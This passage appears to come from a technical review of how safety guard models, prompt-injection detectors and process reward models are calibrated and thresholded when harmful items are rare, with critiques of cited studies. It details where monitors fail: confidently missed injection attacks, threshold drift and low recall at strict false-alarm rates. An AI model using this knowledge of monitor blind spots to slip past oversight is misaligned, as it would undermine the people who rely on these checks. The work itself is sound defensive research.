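| Approve everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,702 | 541 | 10,243 | 15,112 | 63,802 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18,414 | 87 | 18,501 | 19,284 | 27,114 |
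| GPT-4.1 mini | 5,643 | 249 | 5,892 | 8,133 | 30,543 |

OLMo has a lower total weighted error than approving everything only if a miss counts as much as at least 21 false alarms, and at those weights Qwen's total is lower still. Changing the base rate multiplies all of these break-even ratios by the same factor, so OLMo is not the best of the three options at any base rate. It has an advantage on rare harm only if the developer has to use one of the models. GPT-4.1 mini also has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than OLMo.

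The result depends heavily on what the acceptable items look like. Qwen's false alarm rate was 6% on ToxiChat, a set of online dialogues, but 28% on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones written to look dangerous. If 1% of items are unacceptable, Qwen's error rates on ToxiChat make using it better than approving everything once a miss is 6 times as bad as a false alarm. With its error rates on XSTest, a miss would have to be 28 times as bad.

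These figures are also based on each model's own verdict, which partly depends on the prompt. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in tests of four models on three datasets. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the model's errors changed from mostly misses to mostly false alarms, or the reverse. On a dataset of moral judgements, OLMo's false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. A fairer comparison of R would first set a threshold for each model's scores to minimise the expected cost, given the expected base rate and the costs of misses and false alarms.

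### Temperature scaling

How well a 1% threshold works depends on how accurate the guard's probability estimates are near 1%. If an action has a 5% risk but the guard estimates 0.5%, the guard approves it. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, approving the action causes 5 units of harm on average, compared with 0.95 for flagging it.

Temperature scaling is the most common fix for overconfident models. It divides every log-odds by the same number, the temperature, which the developer fits on labelled examples. A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 50% without changing their ranking or any decisions made at a threshold of 50%.

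All six of Hu's general-purpose models were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the items and measured calibration on the other half. Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, for example from 0.125 to 0.038 for Qwen2.5-32B.

Decisions at a 1% threshold, however, change a lot. Qwen's temperature was 5.9, which turns a score of 1% into 31%. Only scores that start below about two in a trillion stay below 1%. Such scaling makes some sense on Hu's data, where half of the items were harmful and few deserved a probability below 1%, but it would be absurd in ordinary traffic.

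Temperature scaling cannot correct the base rate, because it leaves a score of 50% unchanged. A developer who has calibrated a model on balanced data must also apply prior correction, or move the threshold to the score whose odds are (1 − π)/(πλ). With a base rate π of 1% and a cost ratio λ of 10, the right threshold on the balanced scores is 91%. With a cost ratio of 100, it is almost 50%, so the default threshold needs no change.

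How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm also affects which items a person should review. Hu tested a rule that sends the least confident half of a model's verdicts to people, which lowered Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remaining items from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because its confidence predicted its mistakes poorly. The rule sends items with scores near 50% to review first. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the hardest decisions are near 1%, and the rule would treat those verdicts as 99% confident.

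### Repairs for existing guards

Guard models are also poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues measured average ECEs between 14% and 29% for guards classifying users' prompts, and between 11% and 28% for guards classifying responses. ECE also varied widely for the same guard. One based on the Mistral model had an ECE of 3% on responses from one chatbot and 30% on responses from another. WildGuard classified prompts containing jailbreak attacks well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%.

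Temperature scaling helped much less in Liu and colleagues' experiment than in Hu's. They fitted each guard's temperature on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. On responses, this lowered average ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight guards but raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for the ninth, MD-Judge. Hu's fitting and test items came from the same seven datasets, which probably explains much of the difference, since a temperature fitted on one kind of text may be wrong for another.

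Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that need no labelled examples. One, contextual calibration, is meant to remove a guard's general leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe". It records the probabilities the guard gives for an empty input, such as a single space, and divides the guard's later probabilities by them. This slightly improved five of six guards on prompts, but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. It made seven of nine guards worse on responses.

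Batch calibration instead divides by the guard model's average prediction over all the test items, which pushes the predictions towards an even split between the classes. On a set of 100 prompts, all harmful, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard 3 from 7.6% to 24.9%. It would be equally unsuitable for traffic that is almost all harmless. None of the methods fully corrected the guard models' calibration.

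### Confident errors in newer guards

Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can be even harder to adjust. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one such guard, which screens text and images, were practically 0 or 1. Its wrongly flagged items score almost the same as its correctly flagged ones, so a threshold can hardly separate them. When Na allowed only 1% of acceptable items to be flagged, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard that Na built to score each item in a single step had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

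Changing the training objective may also help. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to estimate how likely a text would be if it were safe and how likely if it were unsafe, and then compare the two. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, and it made fewer errors with more than 90% confidence, although Qwen3Guard ranked items slightly better. The conversion to probabilities assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a developer would still have to correct for the real share of unsafe texts, which Lek and colleagues noted developers often do not know. They used a threshold of 50% throughout.

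*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for an AI system to read. One detector looked well calibrated on a set of documents, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.2%. On the attacks alone, its scores fell short of 100% by an average of 91 percentage points. Biswas concludes that the overall figure hides attacks that the detector confidently missed.

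The conclusion is right, but the 91-point gap is weak evidence for it. Attacks made up 7.2% of the documents, so even a perfectly calibrated detector that scored every document 7.2% would have had a gap of 93 points. The actual detector's ECE of 6.2% is stronger evidence, because a detector that scored every document zero would have done only slightly worse, with an ECE of 7.2%.

Biswas also reports that across three detectors and several kinds of attack, the average score of a missed attack was always 1% or less. This is largely because Biswas set the thresholds between 0.4% and 2.8% to limit false alarms on ordinary prompts, and any missed attack must score below its detector's threshold. The miss rates at these thresholds are more informative, ranging from 1% for one detector on jailbreak prompts to 97% for another on attacks hidden in documents.

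### Test sets with too much harm

Half of Hu's items were harmful. In the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, the share ranged from 13% to 100%. Two of the prompt sets contained no harmless prompts, so they cannot be used to measure false alarms.

The usual ECE adds to the problem because it groups items by the model's confidence in its own verdict. An item that the model gives a 1% probability of being harmful counts as a "safe" verdict with 99% confidence, so it is grouped with items given a 99% probability of being harmful. Errors at the two ends can cancel out, so even a low ECE would not show that about 1% of the items given a 1% probability are harmful.

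These tests also include few harmless items, so their estimates of false alarm rates are imprecise. *Safety-Flag* has about 700. If a moderator flagged 7 of them, its estimated false alarm rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.1%. Across 100,000 mostly harmless items, that range means about 400 to 2,100 needless flags.

Prior correction cannot make up for test items that are unlike real traffic. To check a 1% threshold, a developer would have to label items from real traffic that score close to 1%. If 1,000 such items contained ten harmful ones, the 95% interval for their true risk would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That would rule out a true risk of 5%, but it would not show whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

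## Guard models trained and set on mostly harmless text

Most guard benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful text than real traffic does. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) built a corpus closer to what an overseer would see, in which 1,535 of 41,944 chatbot responses (3.66%) are harmful. They used it to compare six ways of training guards on imbalanced data.

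### Where the 3.66% comes from

Seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families each answered 6,000 prompts from four public sources. The sources had labelled about half of the prompts "malicious". Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acted as overseer and judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Even for the prompts labelled malicious, it judged at least 93% of the responses safe.

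The base rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If 1% of a product's prompts were malicious, they would lead to harmful responses in at most 0.07% of conversations.

The risk implied by a guard's score also depends on which model wrote the response. Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful responses 1.5% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 6.2% of the time. If the two models' harmful responses were otherwise alike, a score of 50% from a guard calibrated on the whole corpus would mean a 29% risk of harm for the Qwen model and a 63% risk for the Gemma model. But the models mostly failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. Correcting the guard's prior for each model's rate of harmful responses would therefore be approximate at best.

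Annotators disagree about what is harmful. Two people labelled the same 1,050 responses, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. The judge marked 163. The two people gave the same label 92.6% of the time, but most of that agreement was on safe responses. These figures imply that both people marked only 93 of the 171 responses that at least one of them considered harmful.

The sample must have included extra harmful responses, because the judge marked 15.5% of it as harmful. If Mishra and colleagues otherwise chose responses at random, about 5.6% of the whole corpus would be harmful by the first person's standard and 3.1% by the second's. By the first person's standard, the judge would also have labelled nearly half of the corpus's harmful responses as safe. It missed only 23 of the 161 harmful responses in the sample, but the responses it labelled safe make up a much larger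 share of the full corpus, so the same small error rate among them would account for a larger share of the harmful responses.

### Six training strategies and focal loss

The training set had 29,710 responses, about 1,090 of them harmful. The simplest strategy was to train with ordinary log loss, and a second gave harmful examples more weight in the loss. Oversampling repeated harmful examples until they made up 20% of the data, so each appeared six or seven times. Undersampling reached the same share by deleting about 85% of the harmless examples. The other two strategies were a weighted form of oversampling and focal loss.

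Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed focal loss for software that finds objects in images. Such a detector may check 100,000 locations in an image that contains only a few objects. It soon classifies most of the background correctly, but each easy location still adds a little to the loss, and together they can outweigh the objects. Focal loss multiplies log loss by a factor that shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain of the right answer:

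$$\text{FL}(p_t) = -(1-p_t)^\gamma \log(p_t)$$

Here p_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and the developer chooses γ. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. With that value, an example with a p_t of 0.9 adds 100 times less to the loss than it would under log loss, and one with a p_t of 0.968 adds 1,000 times less. An example with a p_t of 0.5 or below adds at most four times less.

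Suppose a guard gives the right label a probability of 99% for each of 99,900 acceptable actions, but only 10% for each of 100 unacceptable ones. The acceptable actions account for 81% of the total log loss but only 0.05% of the total focal loss, so training with focal loss concentrates on the unacceptable actions.

A new classifier normally gives both classes a probability of about 50%, so errors on the common class dominate the first steps of training. Lin and colleagues also lowered the initial probability of the rare class to about 1%, which made training more stable with ordinary log loss as well.

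However, focal loss distorts probabilities. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that when γ is above zero, the score that minimises focal loss need not equal the true probability. The table below shows the scores that minimise the loss when γ is 2 and there are no class weights.

| True risk | Score that minimises focal loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 19% |
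| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |

Every score moves towards 50%. Prior correction cannot undo this because it shifts all log-odds by the same amount, while here they rise by 4.4 at a true risk of 0.1%, by 2.4 at 2%, and not at all at 50%. The scores keep their order, so a developer can recalibrate them on held-out data.

### What fine-tuning changed

Mishra and colleagues trained five guards and chose a strategy for each. The table shows how the guards performed, given both the prompt and the response, before and after training. The test set had 6,998 responses, of which 3.56% were harmful.

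| Guard | Chosen strategy | Precision | Miss rate | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary log loss | 8% → 64% | 39% → 25% | 0.08 → 0.68 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 47% → 61% | 57% → 25% | 0.36 → 0.65 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 17% → 75% | 55% → 12% | 0.25 → 0.89 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 50% → 58% | 27% → 24% | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 6% → 60% | 46% → 29% | 0.10 → 0.71 |

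Every guard improved. Much of the gain probably came from learning this judge's definition of harmful, since the guards' developers had used other definitions and had built some guards to classify only prompts. The same judge also labelled the test set, so copying its mistakes would raise a guard's score.

The results are weak evidence about which of the six strategies works best. Mishra and colleagues chose the strategy with the lowest miss rate on a validation set, and used the F1 score to decide when miss rates were within two percentage points. The validation set contained about 190 harmful responses, so two percentage points is about four responses. That is less than the sampling error, so some of the choices may be due to chance. The paper reports test results only for the chosen strategies, and the guards differ in size and earlier training, so Llama Guard's lead doesn't show that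 weighting works best. For one guard, Mishra and colleagues chose ordinary log loss, even though they say that plain fine-tuning does not work well on such imbalanced data.

The researchers did not measure calibration either. Oversampling harmful responses to 20% of the training data multiplies the odds of harm by 6.5, so a response with a 3.7% risk should score about 20%. This didn't affect the guards' decisions, because the researchers set each guard's threshold afterwards to maximise F1 on the validation set.

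Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. F1 is twice the number of harmful items caught, divided by the number flagged plus the number harmful. Flagging one more item with risk p adds 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Llama Guard reached an F1 of 0.81, so its threshold corresponds to a risk of about 40%. That threshold would be right if a miss were 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, but many developers would consider a miss much worse than that.

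Llama Guard's precision of 75% also depends on the test set's base rate. The model's false alarm rate was about 1.1%. At that rate, its precision would be about 5% if only 0.07% of responses were harmful. The false alarm rate might well be lower on ordinary prompts, but this test set cannot show by how much.

### Setting a threshold on harmless traffic

A developer with no harmful examples can still set a threshold from a target false alarm rate, for example by flagging only the top 1% of scores in a large sample of harmless traffic. If later harmless traffic resembles the sample, the guard will flag about 1% of it. The developer doesn't need to know the base rate, assign weights to errors, or calibrate the scores.

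Karne (2026) set thresholds for seven monitors this way in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Karne first removed conversations flagged as toxic. Only 100 of the 10,000 prompts score above such a threshold, so the actual false alarm rate on similar traffic could be from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

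An overseer may approve some harmful actions by mistake. Suppose 100 of 100,000 approved actions are unacceptable, and the guard gives these the highest scores. If the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of approved actions, the guard flags the top 1,000. The unacceptable ones raise the threshold only slightly, and the true false alarm rate is 0.9%. If the developer sets it to flag 0.1%, all 100 flagged actions are unacceptable, and the threshold ends up above the score of every acceptable action. The guard would then miss many harmful actions that it could have caught while keeping false alarms within 0.1%. A developer who wants a very low false alarm rate should therefore have someone review the highest-scoring approvals before setting the threshold.

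A limit on false alarms does not determine how many harmful requests a monitor misses. Karne collected 647 harmful requests and checked which ones a protected chatbot would answer. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, the monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the chatbot refused as one it answered. A monitor with a low average miss rate can therefore still miss many of the requests that the chatbot would answer, which are the ones it is needed for.

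### When harmless traffic changes

Karne applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. The monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of them, instead of 1%. In this collection, 79% of prompts were in English, compared with 46% in WildChat, and 28% contained placeholders for redacted personal details. Returning to a 1% false alarm rate on LMSYS-Chat-1M required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts, and every monitor then missed more harmful requests.

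Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger change. The study's guard scores how closely an AI agent's e-mail reply resembles the records the agent retrieved, because close copying may mean that the agent is passing on planted instructions. But close copying was often correct, because half of the legitimate tasks explicitly required quoting text or reusing a template.

Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies, none of which triggered an alert. When the request templates and record formats were new, the guard flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from another. The stricter threshold also cut the number of harmful replies the guard caught from 11 of 19 to 1. In an earlier test, where the new replies shared templates with the calibration set, the same approach had produced no false alarms.

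Part of the problem was that the calibration set had little variety for its size. If its 192 replies were independent, seeing no alerts would put the false alarm rate below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. But the replies came from only 24 templates. If replies to the same template tend to get similar scores, the set is closer to 24 observations, and the rate could be as high as 12%. Adding more kinds of request would have helped more than adding replies to the same ones. This uncertainty still cannot explain a rate of 35.9%, so the new templates and formats must also have mattered.

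False alarms can be concentrated among a few users even when the overall rate is close to its target. In *TopoGuard*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested guards that inspect the documents a question-answering system retrieves, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless questions. On new harmless questions, a simple guard that measures how similar the documents are to each other flagged 1.4% overall, but 5.3% of the quarter whose documents were least similar. That quarter accounted for about 19 of every 20 false alarms. People who regularly ask questions that span several subjects would therefore get false alarms much more often than average.

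A threshold set on one kind of input can also fail on another. Mishra and colleagues tested whether their guards could stop a harmful response before the chatbot had finished writing it. With the first 30% of the response, the guards achieved about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. But with only the prompt, Llama Guard flagged almost everything at the threshold set for full responses. A developer who wants to check unfinished responses needs a separate threshold for each stage.

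Checking an answer repeatedly also creates more chances for a false alarm. Na had a guard check each answer after every sentence, with a threshold of 50%. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. A guard with a 1% false alarm rate per sentence and independent errors would interrupt 18% of harmless 20-sentence answers. To keep the rate at 1% per answer, a developer can record the highest score in each harmless answer and set the threshold so that only 1% of those maximums exceed it.

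When harm is rare, a developer can detect many of these problems without new labels. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful and a guard catches nearly all of it, a guard with a 1% false alarm rate should flag about 1.1% of traffic. If the share flagged rises to 3%, either harmless traffic has changed or harm has increased a lot. Someone should read a sample of the flagged traffic before resetting the threshold, because resetting it during a wave of attacks would make the guard more lenient just when harm is common.

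### Scores that are nearly all 0 or 1

A threshold can select the top 1% of harmless items only if those items score higher than the rest. If 5% of harmless items score exactly 1, any threshold flags all of them or none. This is why the reasoning guard that Na tested, whose scores were nearly all 0 or 1, lost most of its recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

Karne had a similar problem with gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an open model that reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. The score threshold for a 1% false alarm rate was within one hundred-millionth of 1, so some verdicts depended on numerical noise. Between 17% and 25% of verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs. When Karne tried to set false alarm rates of 5% and 10%, the closest available rates were 4.0% and 7.2%.

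### Training on 99% or 100% safe examples

The guards in Mishra and colleagues' study had more than a thousand harmful examples to learn from. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) examined training with almost none in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They studied how to get a language model to judge whether something is true without reliable human labels. In one test, the model judged sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Given the amount of data available, the 99% safe set can have contained at most about 19 malicious sequences.

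Several of the methods look for a pattern in the model's activations. The researchers asked the model whether each sequence was suspicious, added "Yes" as the answer and recorded the activations, then did the same with "No". Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels, looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Another method that uses no labels takes the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most.

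Both methods first subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes differences that come only from the words "Yes" and "No". But if every training sequence is safe, the right answer is always "No". The subtraction should then also remove the difference between right and wrong answers, which is what the methods are supposed to find.

When 99% or 100% of the training data were safe, no method that used those data had an AUROC above 0.75. The best result came from a probe trained on a different task, using labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger. Its training included no command sequences, so the balance of safe and malicious sequences could not affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. CCS reached 0.75 with the smaller model when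 half of the training sequences were malicious.

Canavan and colleagues also trained the methods on solutions to school mathematics problems, where imbalance was not always harmful. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and the method based on variation did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was incorrect. The researchers describe the second result as surprising, and the subtraction should have caused the same problem in both cases. A developer therefore cannot predict from the imbalance alone whether such a method will fail.

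The results for the command sequences may be too optimistic. A method without labels doesn't show which end of its scale means "safe", so the researchers chose whichever gave the higher AUROC. A developer with no known malicious examples could not do this. In addition, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have improved its ranking by detecting that model's style.

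An overseer's record is labelled, which makes it easier to learn from. Still, the larger model's result suggests that when the record contains almost no rejections, labelled examples from another task may help more than additional approved actions. The evidence comes from one kind of malicious behaviour and one successful model, so this needs testing on other behaviours and models.

### Finding harmful examples

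Developers can also look for more harmful examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale attempt to do this for OpenAI's moderation system. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so annotators would have to read almost 600,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 hateful threats.

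They used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. One part of each batch was a random sample of traffic. Another came from prompts that the model scored above a threshold for some category of harm, and a third from prompts with scores close to 50%, where the model was least certain. They then made the selection more varied, had people label it, and retrained the model. This found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling and improved performance on rare categories up to tenfold.

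Active learning also changes the mix of examples in the harmful class. Suppose a million prompts include 400 about self-harm, and the model gives 300 of them high scores and the other 100 scores close to zero. Annotators who review every high-scoring prompt and a random 1% of the rest will find the 300 and about one of the 100. The kind of self-harm prompt that the model misses makes up a quarter of the self-harm prompts in the traffic but only about 0.3% of those in the new training data. Prior correction cannot fix this. Giving the one missed example a weight of 100 restores the right proportions on average, but the model still has only one example of that kind to learn from.

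Markov and colleagues found that auditing randomly chosen labels was of little use because annotators are nearly always right when almost everything is harmless. For each category, they instead audited ten examples labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%. The second group can reveal harmful examples that annotators wrongly labelled harmless, but not those that the model also scored low.

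They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to look for suspicious labels in the other half. People checked a sample of these labels, and if more than 30% were wrong, annotators reviewed all the suspicious labels again. This method can find occasional mistakes because the other half contains correctly labelled examples of the same kind, but it is less likely to find an error that annotators make every time.

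### Writing harmful examples

When traffic contained too few examples of harmful text, Markov and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model, write them. GPT-3 produced the first training data for categories such as self-harm, and later imitated real examples from categories that were still rare. People labelled these imitations and checked them for bias, and the researchers saw a clear improvement.

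Adding a large number of unchecked, generated examples made the model worse, perhaps because many of their labels were wrong. There were twice as many of these examples as in the existing training set, and each was labelled according to what its prompt was meant to produce.

Synthetic examples work better when they show the model which differences change the label. An early version of the moderation system classified a neutral mention of a demographic group as hateful, probably because such words occurred mainly in hateful examples. Markov and colleagues wrote templates for insults and filled in either a demographic group or an object, so that only the insults about groups were hateful. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

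Karne's more recent experiments show the same problem with writing styles. A language model rewrote each harmful request in three ways, keeping its aim but varying how directly it was worded. Karne then trained Qwen3Guard on different combinations of requests, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows miss rates on new harmful requests that the protected chatbot would answer, and false alarm rates on two kinds of harmless request.

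| Training data | Miss rate | False alarms: indirect wording | False alarms: alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 58% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 2% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 11% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 12% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

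Rewriting only the harmful requests nearly eliminated misses, but the guard also began to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Rewriting the harmless requests in the same way largely solved this. Setting the threshold would not have revealed the problem, because Karne used ordinary prompts to set it, and the guard still flagged only about 1% of those.

Adding harmless requests that look harmful can also make a guard worse. When Karne added 1,350 such requests from an existing benchmark to the original harmful requests, the guard missed more than 96% of the harmful requests in the test. The added requests shared a style with many harmful ones, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe. Adding the same requests to training data that contained all three wordings of both classes did not cause this failure, but it removed the improvement on other benchmarks.

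A model used to write training examples may refuse to write some of them. Karne began with 714 harmful requests and excluded 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to rephrase, most of them about biology. Synthetic data can therefore leave out some of the most dangerous requests, and a test set made in the same way will not show that they are missing.

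## Reward models trained on mostly correct reasoning steps

A process reward model judges a solution one step at a time and gives each step a probability of being correct, whereas guard models usually judge a whole prompt or response at once. Developers use process reward models mainly in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a long argument. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right.

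The step scores have three main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the developer keeps the one with the best score. In guided search, the scores decide which partial solutions the model continues. In reinforcement learning, they are the reward.

The unacceptable items here are wrong steps, so the miss rate is the share of wrong steps that the model accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it rejects. Most papers on these models count a correct step as "positive", so they call an accepted wrong step a false positive.

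### Why most steps are correct

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. Most later datasets follow the same rule because it is hard to say what "correct" means after a mistake. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* that the labels of a solution are then either all 1s or a run of 1s that ends in a single 0. A solution whose first mistake is in its tenth step therefore has nine steps labelled correct and one labelled wrong.

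Lightman and colleagues report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. The second figure is low because the researchers deliberately gave annotators mostly solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their best reward model so far. Each of these was bound to contain a step that the model had misjudged. In a small first phase without this selection, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly. Neither percentage for the whole dataset measures how often a language model makes mistakes in ordinary use.

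Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, counted the steps in the same dataset as 76% good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. Neutral steps are valid but make no progress or are slightly misleading. Lightman and colleagues, who reported 73.1% correct, must have counted neutral steps in the other 26.9%. Wrong steps alone could not account for that share, because annotators in the main phase could give at most one negative label to each solution, and a solution had about ten labels. The gap between 73.1% and 76% may come from filtering, since the full release has 1.09 million labels and Lightman and colleagues trained on about 800,000.

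Lightman and colleagues treated neutral steps as correct when they scored solutions, which makes 88% of steps correct, or about seven for each wrong one. This imbalance is mild compared with that in the labels of an overseer who rejects one action in a thousand, and it leaves nearly 100,000 wrong steps to learn from.

### Models that accept most wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on mostly correct steps makes reward models rate steps too favourably. It compares five models on PRMBench, a benchmark whose creators made wrong steps by altering correct ones.

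| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.6% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) calls the Qwen model the strongest small open model of its kind. The model recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues blame this on the skewed labels and on log loss, which scores each step separately. In their view, a model trained this way learns to reward fluent, plausible steps.

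### Training on pairs of steps

Their remedy, PRISM, trains the model on pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong. If the model gives them scores r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose the correct step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80. Log loss would push the second score hard towards 0, even though the two steps may share most of their reasoning. The pair loss only widens the gap.

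PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong next step. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong next steps. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a wrong next step if the simplifications that lead to it are still missing. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. They then kept about 132,000 pairs in which the model already scored the correct step higher by at least 0.1, and trained on them in order from the largest score gap to the smallest. This makes training more stable, but it leaves out the pairs in which the model most overrated the wrong step.

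The next table shows the effect of further training on the Qwen model.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.6% |
| Log loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pair loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.6% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM misses about a third fewer incorrect steps than the original model, but it wrongly rejects almost three times as many correct ones. The published figures imply that about 86% of PRMBench's steps are correct, so the share of rejected steps that are incorrect fell from just over half with the original model to about 40% with PRISM.

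Agrawal and colleagues also report that the new scores improved guided search by up to 22% and best-of-N selection by up to 33%. When they trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, PRISM raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 31.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy also rose on two other benchmarks, but it stayed at zero on one and fell slightly on two.

### Is the imbalance to blame?

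The comparison of five models is weak evidence about the cause, because the models differ in their data, training methods and design. GenPRM instead rejects almost half of the correct steps. GPT-4o accepts 42% of wrong steps even though it is a general-purpose model. PRM800K's imbalance also doesn't directly explain the Qwen model's errors, because, according to Duan and colleagues, the Qwen model's developers labelled 860,000 examples in two automatic ways and discarded the 40% on which the labels disagreed.

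The error rates also depend on the threshold, which is usually 0.5. Out of 1,000 steps in PRMBench, about 860 are correct and 140 are wrong. At its error rates, the Qwen model would accept 820 of the correct steps and 97 of the wrong ones, and reject the other 40 correct steps and 43 wrong ones. About 89% of the steps it accepts and 48% of the steps it rejects would therefore be correct. A model that scored every accepted step at 89% and every rejected step at 48% would have the same error rates and be perfectly calibrated. When most steps are correct and the evidence against a wrong step is weak, a calibrated probability that the step is correct will often stay above 50%.

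Agrawal and colleagues' own experiments suggest that imbalance is not the main cause. The pairs contain equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, yet training on them with ordinary log loss reduced the miss rate by only two percentage points (second row of the last table). If the skewed base rate had been the main problem, 132,000 balanced pairs should have lowered the scores much more. However, most of the wrong steps in these pairs were later steps taken from the same solution, which may teach a model little about real mistakes.

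PRISM's lower miss rate is also hard to interpret. Because the pair loss does not depend on the overall level of the scores, training can move them all up or down relative to the 0.5 threshold. PRISM rejects 12.7% of correct steps and accepts 47% of wrong ones. If the scores of correct and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width, the original model would accept about 49% of wrong steps once its threshold was raised to reject the same share of correct ones. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from this shift. But Agrawal and colleagues plotted both error rates at a range of thresholds and found a better trade-off for PRISM, so it probably ranks steps somewhat better too.

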